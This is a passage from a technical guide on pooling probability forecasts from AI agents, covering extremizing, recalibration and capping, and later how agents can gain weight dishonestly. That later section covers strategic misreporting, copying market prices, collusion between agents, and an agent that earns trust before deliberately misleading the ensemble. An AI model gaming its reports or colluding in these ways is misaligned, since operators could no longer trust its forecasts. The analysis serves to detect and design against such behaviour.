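At a = 1.5, the log-odds of a pooled probability of 0.70 rise from 0.85 to 1.27, which gives a probability of 0.78. Values of a below 1 move the forecast towards 50%, which corrects for overconfidence.

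| Pooled probability | a = 1.5 | a = 1.73 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

For K and L, the right factor is exactly 2. It raises a forecast of 0.70 to 0.84 and improves the expected Brier score from 0.193 to 0.181.

The right extremizing factor for three agents could be anything from 1 to 3, even if their forecasts are identical. For example, all three might forecast 0.70 for an event with a prior probability of 50% (its probability before anyone looks at the evidence).

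| What the agents saw | Right combined probability | Right a |
|---|---|---|
| All three read the same article | 0.70 | 1 |
| Two read the same article, the third has independent evidence | 0.84 | 2 |
| Each has independent evidence | 0.93 | 3 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so the operator can't work out the value of a from them and has to get it from past outcomes or knowledge of the agents' sources. Weights can't replace a, because every weighted average of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 is 0.70. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue more generally that weighted averaging does not behave as if it collects the forecasters' information.

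#### Away from the prior

Extremizing away from 50% is a shortcut that can move the forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that moving away from the prior probability is more precise. Satopää and Ungar likewise move the average away from the overall mean.

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 20%, and each of three agents finds independent evidence as strong as in the example above. Each then forecasts 37%. Their combined evidence makes the event 76% likely, but because 37% is below 50%, the formula with a = 3 pushes the forecast down to 17%.

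Platt scaling avoids this by adding a constant b to the scaled log-odds:

new log-odds = a × pooled log-odds + b

A forecast equal to the prior π stays unchanged only if b = (1 − a) × ln(π / (1 − π)). With a prior of 0.33 and a = 1.5, b is 0.35. A pooled forecast of 0.40 then rises to 0.44, whereas extremizing away from 0.50 would lower it to 0.35. The operator can fit both a and b by logistic regression of the outcomes on the pooled log-odds. Because the right b depends on the prior, an ensemble that covers very different kinds of events may need one b per question type.

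#### Extremizing hidden in the weights

A log-odds pool whose coefficients add up to more than 1 already extremizes. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.6 have the same effect as weights of 0.6 and 0.4 followed by extremizing with a = 1.5, so if both agents forecast 0.70, the pool gives 0.78. One of the fixed rules that Peng and colleagues tested on pairs of models gives each model a coefficient of 0.56, for a sum of 1.12, which turns two forecasts of 0.70 into 0.72. An operator who fits log-odds coefficients freely should therefore check their sum before extremizing.

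### Evidence from human forecasters

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. The method combines log-odds and has one parameter, which sets how strongly to extremize. It beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

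That is many forecasters but few outcomes, and the precision of the fitted a depends mainly on the number of outcomes. If pooled forecasts are typically 0.2 or 0.8 and the right value of a is 1.5, the standard error of the fitted a is about 2.3/√n for n independent questions. With 69 questions, a 95% interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.0. With 300 questions, it would still run from 1.24 to 1.76.

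*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger test, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to a prediction market or to polls, in which participants stated probabilities alone or in teams of up to 15 (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*). Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. Team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave less weight to older forecasts and more to people with better records, and recalibrated the result.

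Their lead was largest at the start of long questions. The age discount here gives less weight to older forecasts on a question that is still open, because newer forecasts use newer information. This is separate from discounting old scores in a track record. An operator whose agents update at different times needs both.

The comparison supports using the three steps together, but it doesn't show how much extremizing contributed. The same limitation applies to a headline figure from the project, that its aggregation algorithms improved accuracy by about 35% over an unweighted average.

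### The case for and against a fixed factor

An operator with no track record can't fit *a* and might prefer a standard value. Neyman and Roughgarden give a theoretical argument for one in another paper from 2022, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They analyze how well an operator can do if an adversary chooses what each forecaster knows.

Without assumptions about how the agents' information is related, the operator can't combine their forecasts usefully. Suppose an event happens if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and each agent sees one coin. Both agents have to forecast 0.5, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that each agent's information adds less when the others' is already known. Under that assumption, averaging the forecasts and moving the average away from the prior by a constant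 factor gives a better guarantee than is possible without knowing the prior. The *AIA Forecaster* report takes its factor of √3, or about 1.73, from this work.

As a rough example, suppose five agents each forecast 0.60 for an event with a prior of 50%. The right answer is 0.60 if they all saw the same evidence and 0.88 if their evidence is independent. Moving the average √3 times as far from the prior gives 0.67, which is off by 0.07 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. The plain average is correct in the first case but off by 0.28 in the second. The constant factor therefore reduces the worst error but adds a smaller one when the agents saw the same evidence.

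The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the usual formula, because Neyman and Roughgarden scale the distance between the average probability and the prior, while the AIA system scales log-odds and moves forecasts away from 50%. With a prior of 50%, the two methods agree closely for forecasts near 50%. With a prior of 20% and an average of 37%, Neyman and Roughgarden's method gives 49% and the log-odds formula gives 28%.

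A stronger objection is that the right factor varies. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cautions that choosing the factor adds a degree of freedom, and a factor chosen in hindsight will always look good on the questions used to choose it. The table shows how much the wrong factor raises the expected Brier score when the pooled forecast is 0.80.

| How often events at 0.80 happen | Right a | No extremizing | a = 1.5 | a = 1.73 |
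|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.7 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 89% | 1.5 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 94% | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

For this forecast, a factor of 1.73 helps only if the correct factor is above about 1.3. An operator with no data and no particular reason to expect underconfidence should leave the factor, a, at 1.

### Whether this carries over to AI agents

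The argument from separate information is weaker for AI agents than for people, because many agents use the same few models, trained on much the same text, and they often find the same news. Their forecasts then resemble the first row of the table with three agents, where the right factor is 1. But individual forecasts from language models can also be too cautious.

The *AIA Forecaster* report, published by Bridgewater's AIA Labs in November 2025, found that models tended to hedge towards 50%, and suggests that training on human feedback is probably the cause. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the next few weeks. It calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of standing each week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover small unknown risks.

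The AIA team compared several statistical corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions. Without any correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | n/a | n/a |
| Isotonic regression | n/a | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | n/a | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

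(Isotonic regression fits any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order. The scores for fitting on the same benchmark leave out each question in turn.)

Platt scaling with b = 0 is the same operation as log-odds extremizing. The top two rows differ because the team applied one to the mean of the probabilities and the other to the mean of the log-odds. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. Platt scaling fitted on a different benchmark kept only about half the gain, so operators have good reason to fit it on their own questions.

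The gain probably has little to do with pooling separate evidence, because the system averages ten runs of one model with the same search tools. Averaging improved the score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140, so the runs' disagreement was only about 0.004. By a rough calculation, averaging calibrated runs that disagree so little would leave well under 0.001 for extremizing to recover. The correction gained 0.0064, so most of it must have come from undoing hedging in the individual runs. (The report is unclear on whether it corrected the simple mean or the output of a supervisor agent that reviews the runs. In the second case the gain was 0.0049.)

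In hindsight, the best extremizing factor was 2.27 for the AIA system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median on the same questions. Comparisons between AI and people should therefore apply a correction to both or to neither. The AIA system kept its lead over the superforecasters across a wide range of factors.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, which improved Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant, and 0.016 is more than many weighting rules can achieve. But Metaculus corrected individual bots, and a good ensemble may have less to gain. Platt scaling can also make forecasts either more or less extreme, so the result supports recalibration more than extremizing.

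The need for correction seems to vary by model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no statistically clear gain from Platt scaling for an agent that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the agent saw market prices and by 1.48 points when it didn't. Market prices already combine many people's information, so an agent that starts from them should need less correction.

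Murphy also tried pulling forecasts towards 50% when repeated runs disagreed. In cross-validation, no pull at all worked best, which is evidence against treating disagreement between runs as a reason for caution. This result doesn't show that extremizing would have helped, because the method didn't allow factors above 1.

In addition to accuracy, Peng and colleagues measured calibration by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies in ten probability ranges. Learned linear pools were at least as well calibrated as the strongest model for 69% of pairs. The same was true of log-odds pools for 26% of pairs with learned coefficients and 28% with equal weights. One likely reason is that the log-odds pools had no constant b. Scaling log-odds around 50% can't correct a general tendency to overestimate the probability of yes. A linear pool can correct this by using coefficients that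 add up to less than 1.

Douven's models needed the opposite correction, because they were badly overconfident on questions they couldn't have seen. An operator who had borrowed the extremizing factor of 1.73 from the AIA report would have made them more overconfident.

#### Finding the cause

The mean of p̄(1 − p̄) minus the actual Brier score is positive when the ensemble is underconfident and negative when it is overconfident. For a linear pool, this gap equals the weighted average of the individual agents' gaps plus twice their average disagreement. If, over 1,000 questions, the mean of p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.170, the Brier score is 0.150 and the average disagreement is 0.004, then the gap is 0.020, of which 0.008 comes from averaging and 0.012 from the individual agents' own underconfidence.

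The check needs plenty of data. If pooled forecasts are typically 0.2 or 0.8, the gap has a standard error of about 0.008 after 1,000 independent questions and 0.014 after 300.

### Capping extreme forecasts

Capping extreme forecasts protects any ensemble, not just a log-odds pool, from an agent that misreads a question or mistakes an old article for a new one and is then almost certain of the wrong answer. Murphy's agent keeps its forecasts between 0.02 and 0.98, or between 0.05 and 0.95 if it runs out of time.

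Capping forecasts matters far more under log loss than under the Brier score. Lowering a forecast from 0.995 to 0.98 raises log loss by 0.015 if the event happens and reduces it by 1.39 if it doesn't, so the cap improves average log loss if such forecasts are wrong more than about 1.1% of the time. If they are wrong 2% of the time, the cap improves their average log loss by 0.013 but their average Brier score by only 0.0002.

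Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament and found that 38% of prize winners capped their forecasts. The share was 47% among the top 15 and 29% in the bottom half of the winners. Among winners, capping correlated with the final score (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). But the survey had only 39 responses and asked about many practices, and makers who cap may be more careful in other ways, so the correlation is a weaker reason to cap than the arithmetic.

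The operator should set the limits from the error rate of the agents' most confident forecasts. That takes a long record, because 100 well-calibrated forecasts at 0.99 should include only about one miss. Until the record is long enough, the earlier limits of 0.01 and 0.99 are reasonable for most questions, though too tight for routine questions whose answers are nearly certain.

### The order of operations

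A complete procedure has four steps:

1. Recalibrate each agent's forecast with an a and b fitted to that agent's record, and cap the result.
2. Score the recalibrated forecasts and set the weights from those scores.
3. Pool the recalibrated forecasts with weights that add up to one.
4. Recalibrate the pooled forecast with a further a and b, and cap it again.

Recalibrating before weighting prevents the weights from punishing errors that the operator can fix. Suppose agent M always forecasts 0.7 or 0.3, but the outcome it favours happens 90% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.130. Agent N always forecasts 0.85 or 0.15, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.1275. On raw scores N is slightly ahead, but after recalibration M scores 0.090 and is clearly the more useful agent. (Recalibration also changes what an agent can gain by exaggerating, which the next section takes up.)

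By the rough rule used for weights, fitting two numbers on 300 questions adds about 0.001 to an agent's expected Brier score, while fitting them on 30 questions adds about 0.010. An agent with a short record should therefore use values fitted to all agents together or to its predecessor.

The pooled forecast needs its own correction even if every agent is calibrated after step 1, because averaging makes it underconfident. The operator also has to apply the cap again after extremizing. If an agent's forecast is capped at 0.98 and the pooled forecast matches it, extremizing by 1.73 raises the pooled forecast to 0.999.

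#### Avoiding double correction

Extremizing factors multiply when they are applied in sequence. If an operator extremizes each agent's forecast by 1.5 and then the pooled forecast by 1.5, the total factor is 2.25, and forecasts of 0.70 from every agent become 0.87 instead of the 0.78 that extremizing once would give. An operator can extremize twice without noticing when an agent's maker has built in a correction, as the AIA team did, or when the coefficients of a log-odds pool already add up to more than 1.

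Fitting each step on the output of the steps before it avoids correcting the same underconfidence twice, which would happen if the agents' corrections and the pool's correction were fitted separately on raw forecasts. The operator first replays the record with the recalibrated forecasts and the weights as they stood at the time, and then fits the pool's a and b to those combined forecasts. If the earlier steps have already corrected the underconfidence, the fitted a will be close to 1.

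#### Refitting as conditions change

The operator should refit the pool's correction whenever the ensemble changes substantially. Replacing three copies of one model with three different models gives the pool more separate information, which raises the right value of a. Replacing a hedging model with a calibrated one lowers that value. To refit, the operator can recompute past combined forecasts with the current agents, using only the questions those agents answered.

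Changes in the questions especially affect b. If the prior rose from 20% to 33%, as the share of yes outcomes did in Metaculus's tournament, the right b at a = 1.5 would fall from 0.69 to 0.35. An operator who kept the old b would turn a pooled forecast of 0.50 into 0.67 instead of 0.59. Questions that resolve yes before their deadline also inflate b, so the fit should leave them out until the deadline passes.

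Frequent refitting on few questions adds noise, so the operator should move only part of the way from a = 1 to the fitted value. A suitable share is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the fitted a and τ is how far the right factor typically lies from 1. With τ = 0.3 and the standard error from earlier, a fitted factor of 1.5 becomes 1.17 after 30 questions, 1.31 after 100 and 1.42 after 300. The value of τ is a judgment, and an operator with related questions should use the smaller effective number of questions.

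The operator can also use the update rules to choose the factor. This means running six versions of the pool, with a set to 0.8, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and treating them as six agents under exponential weighting. With the same settings as for the six switch rates earlier, the total loss again exceeds the best version's by at most about 0.9. If the right factor is 1.5 and pooled forecasts are typically 0.2 or 0.8, using it lowers the loss by 0.008 per question compared with no extremizing, which offsets the 0.9 in about 115 questions. Adding a small switch rate lets the factor change later, for example when new models hedge less than the old ones.

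## How agents can gain weight without forecasting better

The update rules in earlier sections treat every forecast as the agent's honest opinion. But when weight depends on forecasts, an agent can sometimes gain more weight by reporting something else. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want weight in any human sense, because its builder may earn money according to its weight, its training may reward weight, or its developers may keep whichever version gains the most.

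### Why a proper score is not enough

Exponential weighting multiplies an agent's weight by exp(−η × Brier score). An honest report gives the best expected Brier score, but not the highest expected multiplier.

Suppose an agent believes an event has probability b and reports q. Before normalization, its expected multiplier is

b exp(−η(1 − q)²) + (1 − b) exp(−ηq²)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero and taking logarithms gives

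ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + η(2q − 1)

The last term pushes the report away from 50%, and it grows with the learning rate. The table shows the best report for three beliefs.

| Learning rate η | Believes 55% | Believes 70% | Believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 71% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 75% | 93% |
| 1 | 60% | 81% | 96% |
| 2 | 81% | 93% | 98% |

Under log loss with η = 1, an agent's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent believes an event has probability b and reports q, the expected multiplier is bq + (1 − b)(1 − q). This is linear in q, so an agent that believes 70% maximizes the expected multiplier by reporting 100%, though it loses all its weight if the event doesn't happen.

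Agents therefore gain more from exaggerating their forecasts when weights adapt quickly. If η is small, the multiplier is almost a linear function of the Brier score, so the forecast that optimizes the expected score also nearly maximizes the expected multiplier. With a large η, the multiplier curves, and a few excellent scores raise expected weight by more than the bad ones lower it.

However, exaggerating increases an agent's weight only on average. At η = 2, an agent that believes 70% but reports 93% on 50 questions has about 30 times the expected weight it would have if it reported honestly, but its typical weight is about 180 times smaller. This is because the logarithm of the weight depends directly on the total Brier score, which exaggeration makes worse. The whole gain in expected weight comes from rare lucky streaks. Exaggerating therefore makes little sense for a builder with one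 agent and a long horizon, but more sense for a builder with many agents who needs only one to do well.

The regret bound still holds, but only for the forecasts that agents report. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, point out that such guarantees don't immediately imply anything about what the agents believe. If every agent believes 70% and reports 93%, the ensemble's total loss over 400 questions is about 21 higher than it would be with honest reports. Its regret can still be zero, because the best agent exaggerated too.

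#### When weights are shares

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also show that multiplying each agent's weight by 1 − η × Brier score, instead of by an exponential, lets an agent maximize its unnormalized weight by reporting honestly. But an agent's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that honest reporting is no longer always the best strategy once the weights are normalized.

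In their example, one agent believes the event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so the total shrinks and each unit of weight the agent keeps becomes a larger share of it. This makes a good score worth more if the event happens, so the agent should report more than 50%. With η = ½, its best report is about 53% in an ensemble of three agents and 64% in an ensemble of 20.

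Normalization also makes agents exaggerate away from the other agents' forecasts instead of away from 50%. Suppose 20 agents have equal weights under exponential weighting with η = 2. Nineteen of them forecast 90%, and the last believes 70%. The last agent maximizes its expected share by reporting about 15%, which gives it 7.0% instead of the 5.7% it would expect from reporting honestly. At η = ½ it would report 65%. If it agreed with the others, it would have no reason to misreport.

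Recalibrating each agent before scoring it, as the previous section recommends, removes part of the incentive to exaggerate. An agent that always exaggerates will soon have a fitted factor below 1, which pulls its forecasts back toward 50%. A single factor can't undo all of the exaggeration, because the best amount varies with the agent's belief. At η = 2, the best exaggeration multiplies the log-odds of a 55% belief by about 7 and those of a 90% belief by about 1.9. An agent could also choose to exaggerate only on questions where it disagrees with the others. Operators can look for this by checking whether an agent is much more overconfident on those questions.

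### What has been observed

Of the main routes to unearned weight, only copying is well documented among AI forecasters.

| Route | Among AI forecasters | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating for expected weight | Derived only | None needed for the mathematics |
| Taking risks to finish first | Unclear | Human contest winners have described doing it |
| Choosing easy questions | Derived only | Scoring rules on human platforms reward it |
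| Copying a crowd or market | Observed | Scoring rules on human platforms reward it |
| Entering under many names | Derived only | Contest rules guard against it |
| Coordinating reports | Derived only | AI agents collude on prices in simulations |
| Earning trust, then misusing it | Derived only | Theory for a simplified case |

### Taking risks to finish first

If only first place is rewarded, an agent should maximize its chance of winning, which can conflict with improving its expected score. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters in this position should exaggerate their forecasts. Exaggerating worsens their average score but makes their scores more variable, which helps anyone who is unlikely to win with an ordinary result.

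*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that having many questions in a competition doesn't always make forecasters report honestly, though many people had assumed it would. In the paper's model, one forecaster knows the probability of every event. The others know nothing, so their honest forecast is always 50%.

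If an informed forecaster competes against one uninformed rival on a single question, and one outcome is 70% likely, the informed forecaster should predict that outcome with certainty. The rival would then win 30% of the time by answering 50%, or 40% of the time by choosing 0% or 100% at random.

The informed forecaster has a reason to hedge even with many questions, but it is a very weak one. Suppose the forecaster knows that one outcome of each event is 90% likely. If it reports 90%, it beats rivals who answer 50% only if more than 70% of the likelier outcomes happen. If it reports 70%, it beats them if more than 60% happen. Hedging therefore makes it more likely to beat these rivals, but worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.04 per question. With 32 questions, hedging lowers the chance of losing from about 0.08% to less than 0.001%, so few builders would bother to make their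 agents hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be nearly honest if each has a realistic chance of winning and the result is uncertain enough. Each forecaster's chance of winning then changes almost in proportion to its score on any one question, so a proper score still rewards honest forecasts. Adding questions helps only while the contest stays close, because with enough questions even a small difference in skill decides the winner. When there are several close rivals, each forecaster has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect forecasters to exaggerate again.

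Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question tournament with 30 players to estimate the incentive to distort forecasts. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less when the tournament had about ten or more questions.

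The number of questions can be misleading, though, if their answers depend on the same unknown. Paleka and colleagues give an example with coins that all have a two-thirds chance of heads or all have a one-third chance, with each case equally likely. An honest forecaster says 50% and has a log loss of 0.69 per toss. A forecaster that bets on heads, by always giving it a two-thirds chance, averages 0.64 if the coins favor heads and 0.87 if they favor tails. The honest forecaster does better on average but almost never comes first in a long contest against one rival betting on heads and another betting on tails. A year of political questions can similarly depend on the result of a presidential election.

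Gambling affects weights even without a prize. Under log loss with η = 1, the rival that guessed right will typically have almost 300 times the honest agent's weight after 100 tosses, so the ensemble will follow that rival at the start of the next set of questions. The regret bound limits the damage because it applies to every agent, including the honest one. With 20 agents, the ensemble's total log loss can exceed the honest agent's by at most 3.0. This protection fails if the honest agent leaves or its builder learns to gamble too.

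Gamblers do very well on some groups of related questions and very badly on others, so an agent may be gambling if its scores vary much more between groups than other agents' scores do. It is unclear whether language models gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to commit to one version of the future across many questions, although their evidence is from 2024.

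Tournament prizes give builders some reason to take risks. In the bot tournament for the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus paid $9,658 for first place, $4,477 for second and $3,312 for fifth. Agents can also gain just by making forecasts that differ from everyone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a contest where forecasts cluster and the outcome usually lands well outside the cluster, so a forecaster just beyond one edge wins almost half the time. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds dishonest reporting even among forecasters who share the same belief.

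### Choosing easy questions

An agent that can skip questions can improve its average score without forecasting better. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if it knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.15, it should skip everything between 18% and 82%. An operator most needs help with those questions, and the agent will have too much weight on any hard ones it does answer.

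Adjusting scores for question difficulty removes most of the incentive to skip hard questions, as does the sleeping-experts method, which assigns an absent agent the ensemble's loss. An agent then gains by skipping only when it expects to do worse than the ensemble, which is useful to know. The sleeping-experts regret bound covers only the questions the agent answered, and weights based on raw averages have no such bound. A sign of selective skipping is a rate of missing forecasts that rises as the ensemble's forecast approaches 50%.

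Agents can also exploit the timing of their forecasts. Some human forecasting platforms average a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question is open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only one twenty-sixth of it if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who believes 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks. An operator whose agents update their forecasts should check the scoring rule for this flaw before suspecting the agents.

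### Copying the crowd or a market

An agent can reliably beat most of the ensemble's members by copying the ensemble's average forecast. By the ambiguity decomposition, the loss of the average forecast is lower than the members' average loss by the amount of disagreement among them. If disagreement averages 0.01 per question and η = 2, then after 100 questions a copier's weight grows by a factor of about 7 relative to that of an agent with average losses.

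A perfect copy of the current linear pool does no direct harm, because averaging a forecast with itself changes nothing, but an out-of-date copy keeps the ensemble from updating fully on news. If news moves every other agent from 40% to 60%, and a copier with half the weight still reports yesterday's 40%, the ensemble moves only to 50%. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same effect on platforms with human forecasters.

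Copying a market price is a bigger problem because the price may be an excellent forecast. An agent that copies it can earn a large weight and then keep that weight on questions with no market. The regret bound still helps the operator on questions that have a market, because it prevents the ensemble from doing much worse than the price.

As described earlier, GPT-4.5 copied the prices in its prompt almost exactly. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint, reports that a model scores better on ForecastBench's market questions when its prompt includes the crowd's forecast. To prevent copying, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and Wilson and Bash describe the same precaution for early 2025. This seems sensible, since Metaculus found that its own community forecast would have placed second in the tournament at the end of 2024.

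A regression can test whether an agent's forecasts add anything to the market price. *AIA Forecaster* fitted a weighted average of the market price and its system's forecast to outcomes. On a set of questions from liquid markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the regression gave the system about a third of the weight, and the combination was more accurate than either, which could not have happened if the system had only copied the price. The operator should judge an agent by whether the combination beats the price on new questions, because the fitted weights mean little when the two forecasts are almost identical.

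### Many names and coordinated reports

If every new agent gets an equal share of the weight, a builder can gain weight by entering the same agent several times. Ten copies alongside 19 other agents start with 34% of the weight, compared with 5% for a single entry. The copies make identical errors, so the ensemble loses much of the benefit of averaging. The regret bound rises only from 1.5 to 1.7 for the Brier score at η = 2, but equal weights give no protection against copying.

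Entering agents under separate names also makes gambling safer for their builder. In Paleka and colleagues' coin example, a builder who enters one agent that bets on heads and another that bets on tails is almost certain to own the leader. Covering every combination of five independent yes/no unknowns takes 32 names. If there are 20 other agents, adding these 32 raises the log-loss bound only from 3.0 to 4.0, so the ensemble as a whole is fairly safe, but the winning agent's record isn't evidence of skill.

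A builder can also escape a bad record by re-entering an agent under a new name. In an ensemble of 20, an agent whose weight had fallen to 0.1% would return to about 5%. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster can create puppet accounts that make terrible forecasts, so that its own score improves relative to the average. This works best on questions that few others answer. It does not work against exponential weighting on raw Brier scores, because the puppets' losses don't change the ratios between the other agents' weights.

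Duplicate agents make the same unusual mistakes, and agents placing opposite bets miss in opposite directions on the same questions, so both can be detected from their errors. There appears to be no published case of a builder using either tactic in an AI forecasting tournament, but Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) guarded against them by allowing only one prize-eligible bot per user and requiring makers to share their code or a description of it.

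Agents with different owners could get the same results by coordinating. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes language models that reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and sellers that colluded much more when they could exchange messages. It also warns that reading a model's stated reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. Few studies cover live markets.

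Collusion gets harder as the group grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers running the same DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to reach stable collusion, and four took 542. Five never reached it in ten runs of 1,000 rounds each. Colluding over weights should be even harder, because all sellers can profit from high prices, while a group of agents can gain weight only at the expense of agents outside it. But a group that includes most of the agents can set an equal-weight median to any value it chooses.

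Agents' forecasts can also be correlated without any coordination. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran ten language models in a simulated market where accurate traders accumulated money and therefore influence. All ten were right or all ten were wrong more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper attributes this to training on human preferences. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to merge or down-weight agents, but they are poor evidence of collusion. Forecast changes that happen at the same moment, with no news to explain them, are stronger evidence.

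### Earning trust and misusing it

An agent might forecast well until it has a large weight and then mislead the ensemble on purpose. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a simple version with two agents that each answer yes or no. The honest agent is right with probability μ, and the malicious one knows every outcome and tries to maximize the ensemble's absolute error.

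*Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) introduced the model and the distinction between a malicious agent that plans all its lies in advance and one that reacts to events. An agent that plans in advance can't raise the long-run error above the honest agent's error rate of 1 − μ. One that reacts can do more damage, for example by lying until its weight falls, telling the truth until the honest agent's next mistake restores the weight, and then lying again.

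With μ = 0.8 and equal starting weights, the honest agent's average error is 0.20. This strategy raises the ensemble's average error to about 0.22 at η = ½ and 0.26 at η = 2. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise it above 1 − μ², or 0.36. They also show that a learning rate that falls over time returns the long-run average error to 0.20, because regret then grows more slowly than the number of questions.

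The Brier score gives stronger protection. With 20 agents, η = 2 and the substitution step, the ensemble's total loss is at most 1.5 above that of the best honest agent, no matter how the others lie. But the bound weights every question equally, so a malicious agent can still forecast honestly until the most important question and then lie.

Suppose an agent has built up 90% of the weight and reports 0% for an event that the others correctly put at 90%. The linear pool gives 9%. If the event happens, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.83, which is well within the bound but could still be a disaster for whoever relied on the forecast. The agent then keeps 55% of the weight at a learning rate of η = 2 and 85% at η = ½. A low learning rate discourages exaggeration but reduces a betrayer's weight slowly, so no single rate deals well with both problems. Discounting old losses and using Fixed Share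 also help a betrayer regain its influence.

One sign of betrayal is that an agent does worse when it has more influence. The operator can check by comparing the agent's plain average Brier score with an average weighted by the agent's weight at the time of each forecast. A single lie on one crucial question will not show up until it is too late, which is a good reason to limit how much weight any agent can have on such a question. (The next section covers remedies.)

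### Selection without intent

Most of these distortions can appear without anyone planning them. A developer who tests many versions and keeps the one with the best score will sometimes keep one that made risky forecasts and got lucky.

Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and one version forecasts 70% while another forecasts 90%. The overconfident version has the better Brier score whenever the event happens on more than 80% of the test questions. The chance of this is 15% with 10 questions, 4% with 50 and 1% with 100. Related questions raise these chances, as does testing many overconfident versions that err in different directions. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where the top model is likely to be overrated because its bets succeeded.

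Agents can also learn through selection to exploit a scoring flaw that nobody has noticed. Sempere and Lawsen found that early forecasts on a human platform were too high on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, an error that the platform's time-averaged score rewarded. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately, since people can learn from feedback which habits score well without knowing why. A developer who trains an agent to maximize its weight at η = 2 could similarly produce one that forecasts 93% when its evidence supports 70%. Training on the Brier score itself would not create that incentive.

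Copying can spread in the same way, because a version that happens to find and copy market prices will score well and survive. Whether competition generally makes agents more alike is less clear. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals and that the top of the leaderboard became more crowded, but that developers kept distinct strengths. Their data cover general chatbot rankings. Nobody seems to have run the same analysis on forecasting agents, which can converge more easily because they can all look up the same price.

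## Weighting rules that reward honest forecasts

A weighting rule is incentive-compatible if an agent that wants more weight does best by reporting its true belief. Exponential weighting fails this test, but several closely related rules pass. Which rule an operator needs depends on whether the agents want raw weight, a larger share of the next forecast, or influence over many future questions. Honesty is harder to secure with each successive goal. For agents that plan far ahead, the only rule that makes honest reporting exactly optimal and has a regret guarantee barely adjusts the weights in response to the track record.

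### Agents that want raw weight

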